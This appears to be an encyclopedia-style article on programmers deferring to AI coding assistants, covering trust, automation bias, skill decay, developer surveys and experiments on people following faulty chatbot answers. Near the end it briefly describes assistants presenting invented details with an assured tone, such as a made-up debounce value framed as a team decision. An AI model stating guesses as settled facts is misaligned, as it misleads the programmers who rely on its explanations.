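# Programmers who defer to AI coding assistants: trust, skill and professional confidence

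## What coding assistants do, and what it means to defer to one

An AI coding assistant writes, explains or reviews code for a programmer. It runs on a large language model, as chatbots such as ChatGPT do. The simplest assistants finish the line a programmer is typing, while the most capable, known as coding agents, plan a change, edit the files, run the code and try again if it fails. Some programmers defer to an assistant as they would to a senior colleague, trusting its judgement over their own. This can be sensible, since the assistants of late 2026 are often better than their users at a given task. But deferring can also let faulty code through, and it may weaken the programmer's skill or confidence.

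In an invented example of deference, a junior developer looks after a clinic's booking site, which stops saving appointments one morning because the database rejects the time in each request. The developer suspects the web form, which a colleague changed the day before, but the assistant proposes rewriting the server code to convert times before storing them. This looks wrong to the developer, who worries about the appointments already in the database. But the explanation reads well, and the developer, who has never really understood time zones, assumes the assistant knows better. The developer accepts the change, and the site saves appointments again. A month later, someone asks why the server handles times the way it does, and the developer cannot explain it.

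*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) reports accounts of each part of this sequence from 43 senior software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada, who used AI throughout a semester-long team project. One student could not work out that a wrongly formatted time was making a database request fail, but got the fix immediately after switching to a different model. Another conceded that the AI had "better knowledge than me" but did not follow its repeated advice to change the server code. A third, speaking for a whole team, said, "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did". A fourth found the tool extremely helpful while it wrote code the student did not understand. No student reported the full sequence of doubt, acceptance and later bafflement. All of them took the same course, with unfamiliar technology and tight deadlines,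 so their accounts show that such deference happens but not how common it is.

### From finishing lines to finishing tasks

GitHub's Copilot, which appeared in 2021, proposed the next line or few lines as the programmer typed. The programmer accepted a proposal by pressing Tab, which placed the code in the file. *It's Weird that it Knows What I Want* (2023), a study of novices using Copilot, defined acceptance this way. A programmer could usually read the whole proposal in a few seconds. Even so, the developers of Codex, the OpenAI model behind the early Copilot, named over-reliance by users as a key risk, as *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) notes.

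ChatGPT followed in November 2022. It let a programmer describe a problem in ordinary words, paste in an error message and get back an entire function with an explanation. Unlike a completed line of code, a chat answer gives reasons, which a programmer who cannot assess the code may still find persuasive enough to defer to.

With chat, the programmer usually had to copy the answer into the project and run it. Agents do those steps themselves, often across many files, and the programmer may not look at the code until after the tests pass. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in the second *International AI Safety Report* that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about thirty minutes, up from less than ten a year earlier. As of December 2026, agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An assistant that takes the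 initiative can also change how its user feels about the work. One programmer who tried such a tool in the experiment behind *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) felt less ownership of the code and said the AI seemed "kind of ahead of you in terms of its understanding".

The programmer's job has moved from writing code towards judging it. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a change from a "solution-generative to a solution-evaluative activity". Engineers in a longitudinal study, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), spoke of supervising code they would once have written. Their effort shifted from creation towards verification, though the figures did not show an increase in code review itself. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the hard part of engineering is now deciding whether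 to trust the code.

This shift removed a safeguard that had existed without anyone designing it. Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that a programmer working unaided on unfamiliar code has to understand it first, because otherwise the change is unlikely to work. A programmer can accept an AI-generated change that has passed the automated tests without understanding the code. In the booking case, the developer could restore the site without learning how it handled time.

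Most programmers still want the final say. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, placed the survey answers of 448 Microsoft developers on a five-level scale, from no role for AI to AI that decides and acts alone. Most of the developers accepted AI producing work under their oversight. At the middle level, the AI does the work but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it. One level higher, the developer can veto the work but doesn't have to approve it. The survey asked what role developers wanted AI to have over the next one to three years, so it measures preferences rather than behaviour. Approval protects the software only if the developer can judge the work, and Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers who get out of practice may end up "rubber-stamping" changes.

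### Trust, reliance and deference

In everyday talk, "trust" covers several things that the booking case pulls apart.

Strictly speaking, *trust* is a person's belief that the assistant will do a task well. *What Guides Our Choices?* (2024) gives a common research definition of trust as an attitude people hold under uncertainty and vulnerability. A developer who could check the new server code at a glance would need little trust. *Self-confidence* is a person's belief that they could do the same task well unaided. Psychologists use the related term self-efficacy. Both beliefs are about particular tasks, so the booking developer may be confident about web forms but unsure about time zones.

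*Reliance* means acting on the assistant's output, whatever one believes about it. Software researchers have often confused reliance with trust by using the number of suggestions programmers accept as a measure of trust. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, object that people also accept code for other reasons, such as time pressure, and that many developers use assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. Zhou and colleagues observed one participant paste in styling code from ChatGPT while "not sure" that it would work, which an acceptance count would have recorded as trust. The code overwrote the existing styles and broke the interface.

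*Deference* means adopting the assistant's judgement in place of one's own because one believes it knows better. In the security experiment reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), a participant who was weak in JavaScript said, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did". Programmers often rely on an assistant without deferring to it. A student in the Victoria course used AI only for tasks the student already knew how to do, caught its mistakes and had it fix them. The student who left the server alone believed the AI knew more but still refused to follow it.

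Deference becomes *over-reliance* when the assistant is wrong and the programmer's own judgement or a feasible check would have done better. If the rewrite of the server code was correct, the booking developer deferred but did not over-rely. If it shifted every existing appointment by an hour, the developer over-relied, because they had worried about those appointments and opening one would have exposed the fault. If the fault was so obscure that no reasonable check would have found it, the developer was unlucky rather than over-reliant. The same habit of mind can therefore lead to over-reliance more or less often as assistants improve, even if the programmer doesn't change.

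*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust or confidence and actual reliability. Either can be too high or too low. A developer observed for *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) received a correct link from ChatGPT, did not believe it and searched Google for the answer. A search takes little effort, so the mistake was minor, but a developer who doubted every suggestion this way would lose much of the benefit of a good assistant. Baltes and colleagues take two further ideas from Lee and See's model of trust in automation. "Resolution" is how far trust moves when a system's capability changes, and "specificity" is how closely trust tracks a particular system or situation. Resolution matters a good deal for coding assistants because a programmer whose trust has not changed since 2023 formed it on much weaker tools.

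Trust can be well calibrated but still poorly supported. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers distinguish trust that matches the facts from trust that rests on good evidence. If the booking developer trusted the fix because the explanation read smoothly, and the fix happened to be right, the trust was accurate but unjustified. The developer would have trusted the fix just as much if it had been wrong.

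People also differ in how much they scrutinise the output. *Cognitive offloading* means handing a piece of mental work to a tool while still judging the result. *Cognitive surrender* means adopting the output with little or no scrutiny, so that the tool's answer becomes the person's own. Cassee and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work by Storey, a co-author. They conclude that some of their students gave up judgement over what the AI was doing. Other students never gave it up, and some regained it during the course, so surrender need not be permanent.

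### Automation bias

People deferred to machines long before machines wrote code, and much of the vocabulary for the resulting errors comes from aviation. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an output because a machine produced it, either by discounting contrary evidence or by failing to look for it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied this tendency in the late 1990s with pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, whose computerised displays and aids had taken over work such as calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing malfunctions. The pilots flew scenarios that gave them opportunities for two kinds of error. The paper attributes both to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...", which for a pilot means relying on the aid instead of checking the instruments.

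An error of *commission* is following wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the aid reports a fire, although the other gauges look normal. An error of *omission* is missing something because the machine did not flag it. If the server rewrite was faulty, the booking developer committed an error of commission. The same developer would commit an error of omission if they asked an assistant to review a colleague's change, got back two remarks about naming, and approved the change without noticing that it let any visitor read patient records.

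*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared performance on exactly the same events with and without an automated aid. It found that the omission errors came from having the aid, and that a general tendency to complacency did not explain them. But people with the aid also did modestly better on all the events where it did not err. Removing the aid would therefore prevent one class of mistake and make the rest of the work slightly worse. Any kind of deference to machines is hard to judge for this reason, because the balance depends on how often the aid fails and how serious each failure is.

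In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found automation bias in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. They concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. They gave attention a central role in explaining the bias. A person who is attending to other work may miss an error without having judged the machine more reliable than themselves, so automation bias and deference overlap but are not the same. These findings come from people using automated decision aids, many of them in aviation. Programmers usually have time to reread a change and can run it before release, so researchers need separate experiments to measure the size of the effect in programming.

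Zhou and colleagues did find something similar among programmers. They use the term "suggester preference", which includes automation bias, for preferring the suggestions of a more systematic or automated source without evidence that it performs better. They saw it in 10 of the 14 students and professionals they observed, and in 102 of 808 actions involving an AI tool. The participants later undid or discarded about a fifth of those actions. Because the label describes how someone reached a decision, the resulting code could still be good.

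### Ironies of automation

Automation can also weaken people's ability to supervise it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator monitored it, ready to take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that unused skills deteriorate and that working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback, so automating the routine work removes the practice that the operator will need in an emergency. Automated plants at the time relied on operators who had once run the process manually, and later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Bainbridge also found it ironic that a company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. About thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still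 going strong at 30* reviewed three domains and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

Bainbridge's argument fits programming imperfectly. She called the monitor's task impossible partly because nobody could follow the computer's decisions in real time, but programmers can read code at their own pace. Her point about practice applies more directly. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* gives a first-hand account of an assistant that blamed a failed software build on the wrong setting. The developer caught the mistake quickly because they had seen the real cause many times before. A programmer who had always left such failures to an agent would lack that experience.

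### Three separate questions

The booking case raises three separate questions. The first is whether the deference was warranted, which depends on how the assistant's reliability on such a task compares with the developer's own judgement and the available checks, and on what information the developer had at the time. The second is whether an error got into the code, which can happen even when the decision to accept a fix was well founded, and may not happen when it was careless. The third is how deferring affects the developer, who can be worse off even when every fix is correct. The developer in this case restored the site but learned nothing about time zones, which is a failure of *skill formation*, or acquiring a new ability. A veteran who once handled such faults easily might suffer *skill decay*, losing the ability through lack of practice. Either of them might also begin to doubt their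 competence as a programmer.

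## Which programmers see the assistant as a senior colleague

Few programmers seem to see their coding assistant as a senior colleague. The evidence is indirect, because the large surveys cover what role the assistant plays, how much freedom it should have or how much people trust its output, but not how programmers think its judgement compares with their own.

### The roles programmers choose

In May and June 2024 JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, asked developers what roles they saw AI tools in. The thirteen roles included "tool", "reference guide", "teacher", "junior colleague" and "senior colleague". Respondents could also write in a role or choose "none of the above". In *From Teacher to Colleague*, Zakharov, Koshchenko and Sergeyuk (2025) analysed the answers of the 3,380 developers who picked at least one option. For each option, they used logistic regression to estimate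 how the chance of choosing it changed with coding experience.

The results are odds ratios, which give the factor by which the odds of choosing an answer change with each additional unit of experience. The odds are the chance that a developer chooses the answer divided by the chance that they don't. For "teacher", the odds ratio was 0.883. If 20% of a group chose "teacher", the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25, and one more unit of experience would lower them to about 0.22, which is about 18% of the group. More experienced developers were therefore somewhat less likely to see the assistant as a teacher. They were more likely to see it as a junior colleague (1.170) or a content generator (1.087), or to choose "none of the above" (1.380). The paper does not define the unit, which could be a year or a bracket of several years, so the size of the effect over a whole career is unclear.

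The odds ratio for "senior colleague" was 0.875, but this was not statistically significant because the confidence interval, 0.757 to 1.012, included 1, which would mean no relationship with experience. Zakharov and colleagues also tested fifteen options, which made a chance finding more likely. After they adjusted for this, the p-value rose from 0.071 to 0.214. The survey therefore does not show that less experienced developers are more likely to see the assistant as a senior colleague, but it does not rule this out either, since most of the interval lies below 1.

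The estimate is imprecise partly because so few people chose the role. The paper does not say how many did, but its standard errors, which measure each estimate's imprecision, allow a rough calculation. The standard error for "senior colleague" was almost four times the one for "assistant" (0.074 against 0.019). If both estimates come from the same respondents, this gap implies that at most about 2% of them chose "senior colleague". No more than about 4% chose "junior colleague". Most developers in 2024 apparently did not think of the assistant as a colleague of any rank.

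The result for "teacher" may be better evidence of deference than the one for "senior colleague", because pupils normally assume that a teacher knows more than they do. Zakharov and colleagues suggest that novices look to the assistant for guidance, while experienced developers want a partner who is useful but not necessarily reliable. The two groups had tried about the same number of AI tools, so a difference in that number does not explain the experienced developers' less enthusiastic view.

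The odds ratios also come from the 2024 round of the survey, before coding agents were common, so developers may see the agents of 2026 differently. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) covers a later round, which surveyed 24,534 developers between April and June 2025.

### What programmers let the assistant decide

A July 2026 Microsoft study by Choudhuri and colleagues measures how much authority developers would give an AI. The researchers asked developers what role they wanted the AI to have and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models then applied fixed rules to place each written answer on a five-level scale, at the highest level of autonomy the answer allowed. Two researchers independently coded a sample and agreed closely with the models.

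| Level | What the AI does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Nothing | Decides and does the work |
| 2. Decision support | Makes suggestions | Decides and does the work |
| 3. Consensual | Produces the work | Must approve it before it takes effect |
| 4. Monitored | Decides and acts | Can veto |
| 5. Full automation | Decides and acts | Has little or no involvement |

The AI starts to produce the work itself at the action boundary, between levels 2 and 3 of the scale. The developer's approval becomes optional at the decision-making boundary, between levels 3 and 4. About 74% of the answers stayed at level 3 or below, 10% reached level 4 and 16% reached level 5, so in most of the answers where developers gave up approval, they also gave up the veto.

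Developers who felt more responsible for a task were less likely to let the AI produce the work, with the odds falling by 18% for each standard deviation increase in felt responsibility (an odds ratio of 0.82). One developer explained that approving a change "puts my name on it".

Different factors predicted which developers would let the assistant make decisions. The odds were lower when developers identified strongly with a task (odds ratio 0.78) and higher when the task was demanding (1.20). They were also higher among developers who had more experience with AI (1.29) or were more comfortable taking risks (1.46). Years of software experience did not significantly predict whether developers in the Microsoft study would let the assistant act or decide. In the JetBrains survey, by contrast, coding experience was related to the role developers gave the assistant, and experienced developers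 may be more inclined to call it a junior.

Programmers can also hand over a decision without deferring to the AI's judgment. A developer at level 5 loved coding but said there was "simply too much work to do". That developer might have made better decisions than the AI but lacked the time. Others kept tasks they accepted an AI could do, because they enjoyed them or saw them as part of their professional identity.

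A programmer can also treat the assistant as an authority without giving it any power to act. One developer had questions about new technologies that felt too embarrassing to ask "a more knowledgeable person", and found it transformative to get expert answers from an AI. This is close to how a junior might use a senior colleague, yet Choudhuri and colleagues placed this developer's response at level 2, where the AI only makes suggestions.

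The study does a poor job of predicting which developers will give an AI more freedom. The measured factors, including the type of task, explained only about 7% of the variation in how much freedom they accepted. Allowing for consistent differences between individuals raised this to 49%, so much of the variation came from personal differences the survey had not captured. The sample was also selective, since 1,193 of the 8,000 developers the researchers contacted replied, and the researchers dropped 412 of those for giving no substantial written answers. Microsoft also encourages its staff to use AI, so developers elsewhere may give it less freedom.

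### Trust and use in the latest surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a larger annual survey. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people answered a question about how far they trust the output of AI tools in their work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
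| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 6.6% who trust the output even for important decisions come closest to treating the assistant as a senior colleague, though they may still trust themselves more.

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express any trust to get 87%, which it calls a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is misleading because the answer options changed between the two surveys. The 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, many of whom might have said the year before that they distrusted it. Trust may well have risen, but these figures cannot show by how much.

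Use of AI tools has clearly grown. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used them in 2023. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents used at least one at work by 2026. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that Stack Overflow reworded the question in 2026 and that its respondents are volunteers, reached mainly through its own channels. The exact size of the rise is therefore uncertain.

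Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that experienced developers tend to distrust AI most, while early- and mid-career developers more often turn to it first. It also reports that 49% of daily users in the 2025 survey trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Regular use may build trust, or people who already trust the tools may use them more.

Heavy use is not a sign of inexperience, however. In a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026, 37% of respondents used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) puts the figure at 52% for software architects, who design the overall structure of systems, against 40% for developers and 38% for students. Architects are usually senior, so many of the heaviest users are probably experienced enough to question what an agent produces.

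A 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, Google's research programme on how organisations build software, found a similar gap between trust and use. Salva (2025), in *How are developers using AI?*, reports that 90% used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day, and about 65% relied on it at least moderately for software development. Only 4% trusted it "a great deal" and another 20% "a lot", while 30% trusted it "a little" or "not at all". That 30% was down from 39.2% in 2024, according to TechTarget (2025).

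In each of these surveys, only a small group expresses the strongest form of trust or regard, perhaps 2% in the JetBrains survey, 4% in DORA's and 6.6% in Stack Overflow's. The questions differ too much for these figures to be usefully averaged. They are also about AI in general, whereas people defer on particular tasks. The developer in the booking example could truthfully say, "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", and count the site working again as verification. General surveys therefore probably miss many acts of deference.

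### How distrust and heavy use fit together

The combination of low trust and high use, which Salva calls a "trust paradox", makes sense for many tasks because even an unreliable assistant can save time. Suppose a function takes thirty minutes to write by hand, while asking the assistant for it and checking the answer takes five. If the answer is wrong, the developer discards it and writes the function unaided. With an assistant that is wrong half the time, the developer can expect to spend twenty minutes on average, five for asking and checking plus half of thirty. The assistant saves time on average as long as it is right more than one time in six.

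This only works if the check is quick and catches the errors. Some uses of AI meet that condition. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers used it to generate code in areas they already knew, and only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake reaches users at once. But about half used it to understand an unfamiliar codebase, according to Ardan Labs, and a developer new to the code will find a wrong explanation much harder to spot. Some faulty code also passes the easy checks. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) describes developers' complaints about output that looks plausible and compiles but wastes their time.

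Time pressure, which Baltes and colleagues mention, is another reason for programmers to rely on a tool they distrust. The Microsoft developers were more willing to give up the final say on demanding tasks. Salva suggests that people use AI to support their judgement rather than replace it, but neither survey shows how often people who say they distrust AI check its work.

### Pair programmer, junior or senior

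GitHub launched Copilot as an "AI pair programmer". In pair programming, two people work on the same code together, one typing while the other reviews and suggests, and they regularly swap roles. The comparison presented the programmer and the assistant as equals who could catch each other's mistakes. This overstated what the early Copilot could do, since it would not point out that the plan behind a line of code was wrong.

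As programmers got to know the tools' mistakes, many began advising one another to treat the assistant as a keen but overconfident junior, give it small, well-defined jobs and read everything it wrote. Agents have since made the programmer look more like a manager. In Stack Overflow's survey, the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says that with AI "every individual becomes almost a manager of agents". Managers need some way to judge their staff's work, even if they are no better at it themselves. Choudhuri and colleagues call a developer who has lost that ability a "hollow orchestrator".

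The advice to treat the assistant as a junior combines a claim about its ability with a rule about checking its work. The claim is now often false, given what agents can do, and it never suited beginners, who cannot easily supervise something that knows more than they do. The rule is still sound, but programmers who check the assistant's code only because they think of it as a junior may stop once it starts to outperform them. A better reason to check is that good engineers also make mistakes and someone else needs to understand the change, which is why many software teams review even their most senior engineers' code.

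Reviewing the work also becomes harder when the assistant is the better programmer. An experienced developer who cannot follow a junior's code can reasonably suspect a mistake. If the assistant wrote the code, the developer's confusion is no longer good evidence of a mistake, because the code may be correct but too advanced for the developer to follow.

Calling the assistant a senior colleague is also misleading, because a senior colleague usually knows the history of the project, including things nobody wrote down, whereas an assistant has only the files, instructions and tools that people give it. Stack Overflow reports that 72% of respondents to the 2026 survey looked to the people they worked with when they needed specific answers, while 63% looked to the code and 60% to the documentation. A better comparison may be a very skilled contractor on the first day of a job. The booking developer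 could sensibly defer to such a contractor on how time zones work, but would still have to tell the contractor about the appointments already in the database.

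## How trust in the assistant comes to exceed trust in oneself

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray put operators in charge of a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operators could leave the work to three automatic controllers or do it by hand. As faults occurred, they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. In papers published in 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray proposed that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and to work by hand when their self-confidence is greater.

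*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with the plant. In the first, a fault kept affecting operators' trust for several trials. In the second, a statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. The third gave similar results with different faults, and linked the personal biases to operators' general attitudes towards automation. Two operators with identical ratings of trust and self-confidence could therefore make different choices.

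The difference between programmers' trust in the assistant and their trust in themselves only roughly predicts whether they rely on it, and doesn't predict whether they defer to it. Lee and See note in *Trust in automation* that operators may trust a system but not use it, because they lack the time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Many programmers do the reverse and use assistants they distrust.

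Misplaced trust or distrust in automation can have bad results. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost some of their benefit.

### Rising trust and falling self-confidence

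Suppose a developer rates their trust in the assistant and their confidence in themselves out of ten for a certain kind of task. Trust is 5 and self-confidence is 7, so the developer writes the code. If a better model comes out and trust rises to 8, trust exceeds self-confidence by one point and the developer turns to the assistant. The same happens if trust stays at 5 and self-confidence drops to 4, even though the assistant is no better than before.

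Falling self-confidence matters more for programmers than it did for the plant operators, who did the same job trial after trial. A coding assistant lets programmers take on work in languages and systems they have never learned, where their self-confidence starts low. Competent programmers may also feel slow when they can constantly compare themselves with a tool that produces a working function in seconds. Some of the Victoria students' doubts about themselves fit this pattern. Programmers who stop doing a task unaided also get no new evidence of how well they can do it.

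Low self-confidence can be accurate, as it was for the booking developer, who did not understand time zones. But a developer whose self-confidence falls below their actual ability may drop a correct objection. Surveys that measure only trust in AI would miss this, since deference can increase while reported trust stays the same.

### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists often measure the influence of advice with a number called the *weight of advice*. A person makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate:

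weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For example, a programmer expects a feature to take 10 days, the assistant estimates 4, and the programmer settles on 5. The weight is (5 − 10) / (4 − 10), or about 0.83, so the programmer has moved 83% of the way to the assistant's figure. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

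Whether 0.83 is too high depends on how accurate the programmer's and the assistant's estimates tend to be. Suppose neither is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. If *s* is the typical size of the programmer's error and *a* the assistant's, the weight on the assistant's estimate that minimises the expected squared error is *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²). This is 0.5 when the two are equally accurate and 0.83 when the programmer's typical error is about 2.2 times the assistant's. A programmer who is less accurate than the assistant is therefore right to give its estimate more weight than their own.

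The measure only works if the person has an initial estimate. It therefore cannot capture what may be the most complete form of deference, in which a programmer asks the assistant before thinking about the question.

### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore measured how much weight people gave to advice from algorithms and from other people. Participants made numerical estimates about a picture and forecast romantic attraction and the popularity of songs. Lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who made forecasts regularly. These professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

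Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five studies, people chose whether to stake a reward on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

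Much of the conflict between these findings can be explained by whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had not, while those in the earlier studies became averse to the algorithm after seeing its errors. The results also depend on the alternative, since people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's more readily than to their own.

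Neither set of experiments involved code or a chatbot that explains itself, but they suggest why some programmers might trust an assistant more than others do. A beginner with no firm view of the problem is in much the same position as the lay participants. An experienced developer may discount the assistant's advice as the professional forecasters discounted the algorithm's, which leads to worse decisions if the assistant's advice is more accurate than the developer's own judgment. Programmers may also be less averse to coding agents than to older tools, because an agent that runs its own code can fix many obvious errors before the programmer sees them.

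### Why an assistant can seem senior

Lee and See point to many studies in which people responded to computers much as they respond to other people. If programmers do the same, they may judge an assistant by signs that work fairly well for colleagues. A colleague who answers a hard question at once has probably met the problem before, but an assistant can answer just as quickly when it is wrong. An assistant can also move easily between databases, phone apps and encryption, which a colleague would usually need years to learn. It gets that breadth from training on an enormous amount of text, which is unlikely to include the appointments in one clinic's database.

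Fluent code has a similar effect. Osmani (2026) notes in *Cognitive Surrender* that generated code compiles, passes automated style checks and looks like the rest of the file. Such tidiness suggests care when a person wrote the code, but an assistant produces it by default, so a change that reads well may still save two records in the wrong order.

An assured tone can mislead even more directly. Osmani gives the example of an assistant explaining that "we use a debounce of 300ms here to avoid jank". A debounce is a short delay that stops a program from reacting to every keystroke. The "we" suggests that the team chose the figure, when the model may have made it up. A colleague would risk some embarrassment by inventing a number, and would probably say if they were guessing. Osmani is drawing on personal experience, so it is uncertain how strongly each of these signs affects programmers.

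A sign that an answer is right is useful only if it is much more common with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and sounds confident in 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. A confident tone then raises the chance that an answer is right from 90% to only 90.3%. If instead right answers pass a certain test 98% of the time and wrong ones pass it 20% of the time, passing raises the chance to about 98%. A programmer may well be right that the assistant is highly capable, but can learn very little from its tone about whether a particular answer is wrong.

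### What people do when the assistant is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond to faulty answers from a chatbot. Their three experiments, with a small online replication, involved 1,372 people. Each participant tried seven puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten.

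The participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. In the third experiment, everyone had it for all but one puzzle, and some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including those from people who had the chatbot but chose not to consult it.

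| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they had only a limited ability to tell the two apart. Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, from 20.0% to 42.3%. But even with payment and feedback, people did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of the puzzles right when it was right and 12.1%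 when it was wrong.

Across all the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time. Osmani repeats this figure without saying that it covers only people who consulted the chatbot. Shaw and Nave count every such case as cognitive surrender, but an answer alone doesn't reveal how much thought went into it. Someone might have worked on the puzzle and reached the same wrong answer before seeing the chatbot's. More than half of the answers in the group without a chatbot were wrong, so this must have happened fairly often. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm that the wrong answers did.

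Consulting the chatbot also made some sense. In the first experiment, people who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right overall, slightly more than those working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Anyone who had used ChatGPT before would also have had reason to expect more accurate answers. Their mistake was skipping the arithmetic that would have exposed a bad answer, so many of these cases are over-reliance as well as deference.

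The chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence in the answers was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, and confidence did not fall significantly as people received more wrong answers. In the third, people rated their confidence after each puzzle and were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right.

Shaw and Nave measured people's confidence in answers they gave with help available, not their confidence in working alone, so this result is compatible with the idea that deference can come from falling self-confidence. A programmer can become more confident that the code is right while becoming less confident that they could have written it without help.

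As Lee and Moray's account would predict, people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants how well they expected to do unaided, so their results cannot test whether deference depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence. Participants solved short puzzles in a single session and were not chosen for programming skill. A professional who knows the code and will have to maintain it may be more careful.

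### Why experience may not correct the error

Payment and immediate feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants judge when to trust an assistant, though the experiment cannot separate their effects. Programmers seldom get feedback that clear, so using an assistant every day may not teach them when to trust it. If the booking site's new code mishandles appointments only when the clocks change, the developer may not find out for months, and may then blame something else.

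Undiscovered faults make the assistant seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a developer accepts 100 changes, ten of them faulty, and notices three of the faults. To the developer, the assistant seems to have been right 97% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it, which suggests how the overestimate could sustain itself. A programmer who behaves the same way will find fewer faults as trust grows, and will take that as a reason to trust the assistant more.

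Catching an assistant's easy mistakes may convince programmers that they would also catch the hard ones. Osmani observes that engineers usually notice when an agent invents a library function, but are more likely to accept the agent's judgment when forming an independent view takes more work.

Each time programmers use the assistant, they learn something about it and almost nothing about how they would have done alone. Those whose self-confidence has fallen too low could restore it by succeeding at the task unaided, but low self-confidence stops people from trying.

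### What METR's trials found

Developers can misjudge even how long their work takes. Between February and June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had cut the time they needed by about 20%.

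The slowdown is out of date, since the tools have improved enormously. The misjudgement is still relevant because skilled people made it about work they had just done. They could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI. But the trial measured time, so it does not show that they also overestimated the quality of the AI's code.

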